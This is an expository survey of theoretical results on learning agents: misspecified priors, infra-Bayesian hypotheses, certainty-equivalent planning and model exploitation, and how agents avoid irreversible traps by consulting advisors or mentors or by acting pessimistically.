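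*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an online essay, describes an agent that considers only environments that work like slot machines, where each result is independent of the ones before. The agent takes a bad action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between two values, then switches permanently to a good action. Its regret is tiny under every hypothesis it considers, because a long alternation is very unlikely under each of them. But if the observations really do alternate forever, the agent never stops taking the bad action.

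The essay's author admits that this agent is contrived, and asks whether an agent that plans optimally for its prior would be safer. Such an agent can still fail. It might see messages in Morse code that promise a great reward if it keeps taking an action that reduces its reward now, followed by new promises when the great reward doesn't come. With a suitable prior, the agent keeps acting on these promises for a fixed share of its life. An agent with a simplicity prior may be less gullible. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a predictor with AIXI's kind of prior learns that every second bit in a sequence is always the same, even if no computer could generate the other bits.

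A false model can also be good enough. In their 2014 experiments, Guez and colleagues gave an agent descriptions of real mushrooms, of which 51.8% were edible. Eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gave −15, and ignoring one gave 0. Eating at random loses about 4.6 per mushroom on average. The agent assumed that mushrooms come in an unknown number of types with typical features, although the data didn't arise that way. It still gained more reward than it lost, starting with no examples, while Thompson sampling with the same model did worse. Although the agent's assumption was false in detail, it correctly implied that similar mushrooms tend to be similarly safe.

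### An agent smaller than its world

An agent could try to guarantee realizability by using a broader prior. According to the "big world" argument, no real agent can make its prior broad enough, because an agent is always smaller than its environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an exact MDP for the real world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the physical world performs far more computation than any agent within it. An agent that is part of its world also has to model itself, and a complete self-model would be as big as the agent. Even AIXI has trouble modeling itself, because no computer can run it and so it doesn't appear in any of the environments it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as believing that it acts on the world from outside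 and that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy.

Worlds with several learners raise a further difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may lie outside it, and if one player uses such a strategy, the other's assumption is false. Theorists have found sets that avoid this problem, but the known general solution requires agents with unlimited computing power.

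The size argument isn't quite conclusive, because a short description can generate a very large world. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions. But to use Bayes' rule, it would have to calculate the probability of each observation under those laws, which a small agent can't do. Bayesian planning assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so logical uncertainty is a problem even when the prior includes the truth.

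### Pretraining as a source of priors

An agent can acquire a prior through training. In meta-learning, designers train a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Suppose they train a neural network to predict the next toss in many sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias. If all biases are equally common in training and the first three tosses of a new coin are heads, the best prediction is a 4/5 chance of another head. An agent that starts with all biases equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule makes the same prediction. A well-trained network can therefore act as if it had a prior and updated it, although nobody programmed either. Its prior reflects the mix of tasks in its training.

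Genewein and colleagues extend this idea to language models. They suggest that pretraining a model to predict an enormous range of text approximates the predictive part of AIXI, that the approximation improves with scale, and that adding planning would produce a general agent. On this view, the training data largely determine the prior, as the choice of programming language does in AIXI, so one way to make the prior less arbitrary is to gather data from as many interesting sources as possible. They call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They also warn that watching others act may not teach a system what its own actions would cause.

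Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that the best models can partly predict the results of AI experiments. This fits the idea that training gave the models a useful prior about such experiments, but it doesn't show that they update that prior as Bayes' rule requires, or that they would do well in a field their training barely covered.

### Replacing one distribution with a set

Another response is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel helped to develop, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for the results of each action. The real results may follow any distribution in the set, and which one they follow can change from round to round or depend on what the agent has done. Appel and Kosoy's example is a household robot, which can learn fairly precise probabilities for how objects move but only loose limits on what people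 will do.

The infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by the lowest average reward that the set allows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round. The agent chooses the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent must start with a prior over the possible probabilities, and some priors would make it choose the first machine.

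This weakens the assumption of realizability. One of the agent's hypotheses still has to be true, but it can be as modest as "this machine pays out at least 40% of the time". Regret is then defined against the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. If several are true, an agent with low regret earns at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. Appel and Kosoy, who use this definition, prove regret bounds that grow roughly like √T, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one class of problems, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the agent's choice to the average result. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so they most likely have no efficient algorithm.

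Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems in which the state doesn't change. In their main test, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also sometimes takes 1,000 from the player. The table gives the median regret of the infra-Bayesian agent and of a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

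| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Bayesian agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent had the same beliefs about which machine paid more, but left the probability of the world being risky unspecified. It avoided the heavy losses of the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, it lost 39.6 through caution, as much as it would have lost by choosing the worse machine 99 times. The test compares only extreme priors, so it can't show how wrong a prior has to be before caution becomes the better choice.

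*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* judges the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents to be "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. A hypothesis that describes only part of a pattern can still prevent some of the failures above. But an agent might have learned only that a hot stove burns, and expect everything else to go as badly as possible. If several good things happen that none of its hypotheses can explain, it has no plan for the situation, and its low regret no longer guarantees that it will keep its hand off the stove. More detailed hypotheses would help, but the essay leaves open how much of the world they would have to describe.

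## When can an agent learn a model and act as if it were true?

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because the agent has to allow for every environment it considers possible. The agent can use much less computation by estimating the environment from data and then planning as if the estimate were exact, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. This lets an agent in an unknown environment use any planning method designed for a known one. It works well if the estimate is accurate, the agent doesn't plan too far ahead, and its actions keep producing data about any part of the estimate that might be wrong.

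### How model errors affect values

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in research on exploration, limits how much an error in the model can distort the value of a policy. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy. Let P(s′ | s) be the real probability of moving from state s to s′ under that policy, and P̂(s′ | s) the model's estimate. Suppose that in every state the absolute differences between P and P̂ add up to at most ε, and that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. If V is the policy's real value and V̂ its value in the model, then in every state

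|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

To derive this, write each value as the next reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ_s′ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the effect of a wrong prediction at this step. A total difference of ε means the model puts at most ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states. One state can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ) more than another, so this term is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is an average of the errors in later states. If Δ is the largest error in any state, this term is at most γΔ. Therefore Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma. If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to ε_R, the bound increases by ε_R/(1 − γ).

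The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It appears twice because a longer horizon allows more model errors, and each error affects more of the later rewards. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the derivation also overcounts, because it adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. They correct this and obtain the smallest bound that holds in every case. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01.

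| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

A model error that hardly matters over ten steps can make the model useless over a thousand. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the agent actually stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the model it has a 0.5% chance per step of falling permanently into a state that gives no reward. Under the model, the chance that the agent is still in the good state is 95% after 10 steps, 61% after 100, and less than 1% after 1,000.

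An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose at most twice the value error, because the model's estimate may be too low by that much for the truly best policy and too high by the same amount for the chosen one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this limits the loss to 0.86 out of a possible 10, but with 0.99 the limit is 66 out of 100. Estimates usually improve with the square root of the amount of data, so when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, keeping the limit at the original fraction of the highest value takes about 120 times as much data. An agent with little data may do better if it plans over a shorter horizon than the one it cares about, although it then ignores distant rewards.

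The lemma also requires the model to be accurate in every state and for every action the policy might take, including actions the agent has never tried. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that requires accuracy only on average over the data, but its bound has an extra term that grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. For example, a model learned from careful driving can be accurate for slightly faster driving but inaccurate for racing.

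### Why linear systems are forgiving

Certainty equivalence works best in linear systems with quadratic costs. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let u be the amount of heating or cooling. The temperature follows

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,

where w is random noise, and the agent pays x² + u² at each step. If the agent knows a and b, dynamic programming gives a simple best policy, u = −kx. When a and b are both 1, k is about 0.618, so the agent corrects about 62% of any deviation at each step.

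Suppose the thermometer is noisy, so the agent doesn't know x exactly. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the best policy has two separate parts. A Kalman filter predicts the temperature from the known dynamics and adjusts the prediction after each reading, adjusting it more if the thermometer is more reliable. The controller then multiplies the filter's estimate by the same k as before. The two parts can be separate because the agent knows exactly how much its own heating changes the temperature. It can subtract that effect, so its remaining uncertainty is the same whatever it does, and it has no reason to heat the room just to learn.

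If a and b are unknown, the agent can estimate them and calculate k from the estimates. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that the extra cost then grows only with the square of the estimation error, once that error is small enough. For example, if a and b are both 1, overestimating b by 10% raises the long-run cost by 0.14%, and overestimating it by 20% raises the cost by 0.54%, about four times as much. The increase is small because the cost is a smooth function of k and is almost flat near its minimum. With N samples, the estimation error is typically proportional to 1/√N, so the extra cost is proportional to 1/N.

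If the error is too large, the agent can fail to stabilize the system. Suppose a = 2, so that a deviation doubles at each step if the agent does nothing, and b = 1, but the agent thinks b = 2. It then applies about 0.88 units of control per unit of deviation, when it needs more than 1 to stop the growth. Each deviation grows by about 12% per step, and the long-run cost is infinite. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier controller by Dean and co-authors, which allows for errors in the estimates. That controller keeps the system stable despite larger errors, but the bound on its extra cost shrinks in proportion to the error, rather than to its square as with certainty equivalence, so caution helps most when the agent has little data.

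### When acting on an estimate stops the agent learning

In the 1960s, the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller in an uncertain system has two jobs. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes them as directing the system towards the goal and probing it to learn how it responds. Feldbaum called this dual control. A controller that relies on certainty equivalence does only the first job, so it can miss a useful experiment.

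Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse showed that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, an agent can act optimally by treating its best estimates as true, provided its actions don't affect how uncertain it will be. This approach is called certainty equivalence. The room with known dynamics and a noisy thermometer meets the condition, but it usually fails when the agent doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026), the agent observes y = θu + e, where u is its action, θ is unknown and e is noise with a variance of 1. If its uncertainty about θ has variance P, the action reduces this to P/(1 + Pu²). Starting from P = 1, an action of 3 reduces the variance to 0.1, while an action of 0 leaves it unchanged. Certainty equivalence can still give the best action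 at a given step, but only if the information gained doesn't change expected future costs enough to favour another action.

Even a lot of data may not help if it all comes from the same policy. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, show that different linear systems can look identical to an agent that follows its estimated controller exactly. In the room with a = b = 1, the agent sets u = −0.618x, so the next deviation is (1 − 0.618)x = 0.382x plus noise. In a second room with a = 1.309 and b = 1.5, the same policy makes the next deviation (1.309 − 1.5 × 0.618)x plus noise, which is again 0.382x plus noise. The best k for the second room is about 0.68, but the agent can't tell which room it is in, however much data it collects with the 0.618 policy.

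The remedy in this case is to add a little random noise to each action. More noise improves the estimates but makes the actions worse. Ignoring constants, noise with variance σ² over T steps adds Tσ² to the regret, and the remaining estimation error adds 1/σ². The total is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, so regret grows like √T. Over 10,000 steps, each part contributes about 100. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly in general. Random exploration is therefore about as good as any other kind here, although it can take exponentially long in an environment such as the corridor with a reward at one end. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller for a related problem. The controller randomises while it has too little data, then switches to certainty equivalence.

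Without such noise, an agent can settle on a wrong estimate even if its prior includes the truth. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) consider a firm that shifts its advertising by an amount x, at a cost of x²/2. Its sales are α + βx plus noise, and it doesn't know α or β. If the firm estimates β as b, it maximises its expected profit by choosing x = b.

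Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm estimates them as 34 and 6. It chooses x = 6 and expects sales of 34 + 6 × 6 = 70. Its actual average sales are 10 + 10 × 6 = 70, so it sees no sign of a mistake. It earns 70 − 18 = 52, but it could earn 110 − 50 = 60 by choosing x = 10.

Kaji and colleagues prove that the firm's estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one, for almost every true pair of parameters and a wide class of policies that respond smoothly to beliefs. Random variation in sales shifts the estimate, and therefore the advertising, but not often enough to reveal the true value. A small change in the estimate produces a small change in advertising, which provides little information about β, so the next change in the estimate is smaller still. The theorem doesn't put a lower limit on the error, so the estimate may end up close to the true value.

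An agent that plans over its beliefs, as in Bayes-adaptive planning, does take the value of experiments into account. But *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that even the best such agent generally fails to learn the truth if it discounts the future at all. As its beliefs become more precise, the expected benefit of another experiment eventually falls below the payoff the agent would give up to run it. The firm in this version makes no mistake by its own standards, since it knows in advance that it will probably never learn β exactly and still has no better policy. Both results assume that the firm learns only from its own choices. Outside data, or changes in advertising that the firm didn't choose, could reveal β.

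### When a planner exploits its model's mistakes

Planning can also make an agent choose actions that its model is unusually wrong about. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all equally good in reality, and the model's error for each is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The model is right on average, but it will typically overrate the plan that looks best by more than three standard deviations. With ten plans, the figure is about one and a half. A more thorough search can therefore make the result worse.

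*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. The paper considers policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. If the direction of adjustment that raises a policy's value fastest in the model differs from the direction that raises it fastest in reality, some small adjustment improves the policy in the model but makes it worse in reality. The paper proves that such reversals exist for every model whose ranking differs at all from the real one, except when all policies are equally good. This holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

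Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates a "safe horizon" within which none can exceed a chosen size. Suppose that the model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step, as in the table above, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The safe horizon is then about 15 steps for ruling out reversals in which one policy beats another by more than 1 unit of total reward in the model but loses by more than 1 unit in reality. A model 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only to about 142 steps.

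Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, studied a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube and move it. A neural network learned from recorded data to predict the results of actions from camera images. They then trained a planner, RP1, to find action sequences that this fixed model predicted would succeed. RP1's failures included grasps that missed the cube even though the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. Better search can't solve this problem, because the model predicts that the bad grasp will work.

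Sommer and Schilling ran the planner, collected its attempts, including the failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. For goals 25 steps away, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one type of world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. An arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time, so these figures make the task look easier than it is. As a share of the possible improvement over doing nothing, the scores rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with the first type and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the second. The false grasps became much rarer but didn't disappear, and Sommer and Schilling don't know when such errors will return.

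MuZero, the program that learned the rules of Go for itself, had an advantage over RP1's first version here because it trained on games that it played with its own planner. If its model overrated a move, it could play the move and observe the result.

### What the repairs give up

An agent can protect itself by planning for the worst model that is consistent with its data. In a robust MDP, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities and, like an infra-Bayesian agent, judges each policy by its lowest value over that set. Suppose one action has an estimated reward of 0.6, accurate to within 0.05, and another has an estimated reward of 0.8, accurate to within 0.3. An agent that uses certainty equivalence chooses the second. The robust agent compares the lowest plausible rewards, 0.55 and 0.5, and chooses the first.

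If the estimate of 0.8 was right, the robust agent loses 0.2 each time. It may never find out that the estimate was right, since it avoids the action that would test it. An optimistic agent would choose the second action and learn from the result. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a similar problem with controllers that minimise the expected cost of the next step. They act more weakly as their uncertainty grows, and may act so weakly that they learn nothing. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) combines a robust controller with experiments on the parameters that matter most for control, to avoid this problem. The agent gives up some immediate performance to run the experiments.

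Another repair is to penalise plans that enter regions where the model is uncertain. The designer trains several models on the same data and checks how much their predictions differ. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the reward for each action to

r − λ × (standard deviation of the models' predictions),

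where each prediction combines the next reward with the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five models all predict a total of 10 for a familiar action, but predict 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar action has the higher average, 12, but a standard deviation of about 5.7. With λ = 1 its score falls to 6.3, so the agent chooses the familiar action.

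Ideally, the penalised value is a lower bound on the reward the agent will receive. However, the agent passes up good plans that the data don't cover, and the designer has to choose λ. The penalty also works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If all five predicted that a missed cube would attach itself to the arm, the standard deviation would be close to zero and the planner could exploit the error as before. *Back on Track* (2026) restricts a robot's planner more directly, by having it search mainly near the actions that an existing policy would take, in directions that the recorded actions support. This reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it, and makes very different solutions harder to find.

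Replanning after each observation reduces the damage from errors without making the agent avoid unfamiliar actions. In *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Slade, Sunberg and Kochenderfer describe the usual method, model predictive control, in which the agent plans ahead but carries out only the first action before planning again. In the paper, the agent also updates its estimate of the dynamics before each new plan. Small errors in predicting a robot's movement have little chance to build up because each plan starts from the robot's latest estimated position.

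When replanning, the agent has to solve a new planning problem at every step, and it usually looks only a limited distance ahead. Slade and colleagues also point out that this method doesn't reason about what the agent could learn. The agent uses information that arrives but doesn't seek any out, so replanning wouldn't help the firm with the wrong estimate of its advertising. A robot arm that replanned after a missed grasp would see that the cube hadn't moved, but it might try the same grasp again unless it also corrected its model. And if the first action of a bad plan does permanent damage, replanning can't undo it.

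## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

A trap is an action whose bad consequences can never be undone. An agent that knows its environment can plan to avoid a trap like any other bad outcome, but one that doesn't may be unable to recognise a trap until it has taken the action. In that case, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret, and the agent needs information about the danger from a source other than its own trial and error.

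### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. In world L, the left door leads to a room where the agent earns 1 at every step, and the right door leads to a room where it earns nothing. In world R, the rooms are swapped. Neither room has an exit, and the agent will spend T steps in the one it enters.

Any algorithm goes left with some probability p. This probability is the same in both worlds, because the agent chooses before it has observed any difference between them. An agent that knew the world would earn T, so the expected regret is (1 − p)T in world L and pT in world R. These add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of T/2 in both worlds, and no algorithm has a better worst case. Over 10,000 steps, that regret is 5,000. One step after choosing, the agent knows which world it is in, but it can no longer use the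 knowledge.

An agent that can refuse to choose has a similar problem. Suppose it can stay where it is and earn 0.6 per step, or go through a door that leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. Staying loses 0.4 per step if the door leads to 1, and going through loses 0.6 per step if it leads to 0. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected regret by going through with probability 0.4, which gives an expected regret of 0.24T over T steps in both cases.

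Bad luck alone doesn't count as regret, so regret would be zero if a fair coin flip determined what was behind each door after the agent had chosen.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to the length of the agent's future. An action that permanently lowers the reward from 1 to 0.99 therefore leads to a trap, although a mild one. An action that loses the agent 1,000 steps of reward but then lets it recover does not, because 1,000 steps are a negligible share of a long enough future.

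### Assumptions that remove traps

Most regret bounds assume that the agent can try again. If it returns to the two doors every 10 steps, it can try one door, see what happens, and choose correctly from then on. Its expected regret is then 5, however many episodes follow. Other bounds assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. If it could leave the bad room in 100 steps, it would lose about 100 steps of reward by choosing wrongly, and its expected regret would be about 50. The essay *Dimensional regret without resets* derives a bound for agents that never restart, but it still has to assume that nothing the agent does can reduce the reward available to it in the long run.

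Some theorists instead redefine regret by comparing the agent with a better policy that starts from wherever the agent now is, whether or not that policy would have led there. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent in the bad room counts as successful by this definition, since nothing it could do there would earn more. Kosoy observes that algorithms with low regret in this sense, across a broad enough class of environments, keep exploring and so eventually enter "every trap they encounter".

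These assumptions suit board games and simulators but often fail in the physical world. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm can't pick the object up again, so people have to watch for such accidents and reset the environment by putting the object back before training can continue. The paper presents an algorithm that reduces this work by learning to recognise and avoid irreversible states, and that asks for help if it enters one.

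Nobody can undo a mistake that kills a patient in surgery or burns up a spacecraft. Developers can let an agent make such mistakes in a simulator first, but Kosoy notes that a simulator may not reproduce all the details that matter.

### Relying on a prior

A Bayes-optimal agent plans over its beliefs and so takes permanent losses into account. Suppose it can earn 0.6 per step by staying where it is, and assigns probability q to the untried door being good. Over T steps, going through earns qT on average and staying earns 0.6T, so the agent goes through only if q is above 0.6. A 1% chance of a good result was enough to justify an experiment in a game of 149 rounds when the agent could go back after a bad one, but if it can't go back, that chance doesn't justify the experiment in a game of any length.

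This policy is best on average under the prior, but it can do badly in the environment the agent is actually in. An agent with q = 0.5 never opens the door, and if the door was good it loses 0.4T. An agent with q = 0.7 opens it, and if the door was bad it loses 0.6T. Neither agent can correct its prior from experience in time to avoid the loss.

In environments without traps, the choice of prior matters much less. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if some family of policies has a regret per step that shrinks towards zero in every environment in the class as the agent becomes more patient. If a countable class is learnable, Bayes-optimal agents learn it from any prior that gives each environment a positive probability. The class made up of worlds L and R is not learnable, so this theorem doesn't apply to it.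 According to the essay, what an agent should do when there may be traps is a big open question, which infra-Bayesianism doesn't address either.

### Watching an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning adds an advisor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates. When it delegates, the advisor acts, and the agent sees what the advisor did and what followed.

The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that loses long-run value, and that in every state it takes a best long-run action with probability greater than ε. It can otherwise perform quite poorly. For example, in a room of slot machines, where no choice is permanent, an advisor who plays at random is sane.

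The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
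3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

At the two doors, which door a sane advisor would use depends on which hypothesis is true, so the agent delegates. If the advisor goes left, the agent can rule out world R without having lost anything.

Kosoy proves that if the agent's horizon is h steps (h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor), its regret grows at most like h^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most like h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of at most 1,000 and at most 10 delegations, and for a horizon of 100 million the limits are 1 million and 100. The maximum share of reward lost falls from 10% to 1%. Regret is measured against the best policy, so the agent ends up close to optimal even if its advisor isn't.

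The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and one of the N hypotheses must be true. The constants grow slightly faster than N^1.5, so having 100 times as many hypotheses makes the bounds more than 1,000 times as large. The assumption about the advisor may be harder to satisfy. Someone who avoids traps in ordinary life may not recognise one halfway through a plan the agent devised, such as building a new kind of reactor. Kosoy has suggested that the agent and the advisor could both keep a written record of their reasons, so the advisor can follow the plan.

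### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world may never see the same state twice, and it can't list every possible environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. The agent faces T situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. It tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T without a catastrophe. This is hard because small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 steps.

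The agent never observes how risky an action was. Instead, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a there, then for any two situations x and x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

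where L is a constant. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot too. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to treat the two spots as very different.

The 2024 paper proves that with local generalization alone, an agent in the worst case must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To avoid this, the mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

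Suppose the mentor operates whenever a score between 0 and 1 is above some cutoff. An adversary who chooses the scores can always pick one in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still be, so the learner can go on making mistakes forever. If the scores are spread out at random, few of them fall in that range once it is narrow. The paper therefore proves its positive result under either of two conditions. The first is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. The second is that the class has a finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on its complexity that the cutoff rule meets, and that the situations are not too concentrated. This means that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed distribution.

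Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The extension also assumes that similar states lead to similar next states when the agent copies the mentor's action. The agent uses the mentor's earlier answers to predict what the mentor would do. It takes the predicted action if the mentor has already taken that action in a state at most ε away, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

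Let n be the number of dimensions of the state space and d the VC dimension of the mentor's class. The theorem for the case with spread-out states is that regret is at most proportional to

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ).

The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. If the agent goes through the wrong door and the mentor goes through the right one, regret includes the reward the agent loses as a result, even if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

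The proof limits the harm each mistake can do. In one dimension, the agent makes about T^(1/4) wrong predictions without asking the mentor over T steps. Each adds at most about T^(−1/2) to the chance that the agent ends up somewhere the mentor wouldn't, because it acts without asking only near states it has already asked about. Together they add at most about T^(−1/4). Over 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 mistakes at 0.0001 each, or a 1% chance of leaving the mentor's path. The agent can lose at most the whole reward by leaving, so its expected loss is at most about 1% of the total, and it asks the mentor on about 1% of steps.

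This takes far longer with more dimensions. To cut the average loss per step to a tenth, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten. It must also measure distances between states perfectly, whereas real systems are unreliable at noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor.

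### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent itself cautious. Their agent has a prior over a countable set of world models. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It asks a mentor for help when this worst-case reward is zero, or when a model of the mentor drawn from its beliefs seems likely to do considerably better. In the two-door example, both worlds are among the models it considers and either door might give no reward, so it asks for help.

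Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. An agent could meet this guarantee even after causing a disaster, so they also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to know what the event is or be able to describe it.

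The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives no reward from then on. No observation before the event can therefore count against the imaginary world. If β is high enough, that world stays in the agent's set, and the agent expects no reward from causing the event. Leike and Hutter used almost the same construction to show that a bad prior can make AIXI follow nearly any policy, but here it keeps the agent safe.

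The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the imaginary world. If w is one in a million, lowering this bound to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Having the mentor make all the decisions at first can help, because it raises the probability of the true world and its imaginary twin before the agent takes over.

The agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But the theorem about new events applies to good and bad events alike, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster may also avoid producing a new kind of medicine. The true world must also be in the agent's set of models, the performance guarantees hold only in the long run,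 and the calculations are impractical unless the set of models is very simple.

### Is the world favourable?

Mentors must themselves have learned to avoid traps somehow. Parents warn children, and people evolved some useful fears, but at some point somebody had to manage without a teacher. Kosoy has suggested that humanity survived mainly because its environment is favourable. One person or a small group can rarely do something that ruins everyone, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as an episode. Kosoy also points out that in billions of years evolution has never produced a gene that destroyed all life.

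That record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if life had destroyed itself. A critic of the suggestion also objected that people avoid traps by thinking. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer because scientists understood what those chemicals would do, and nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error.

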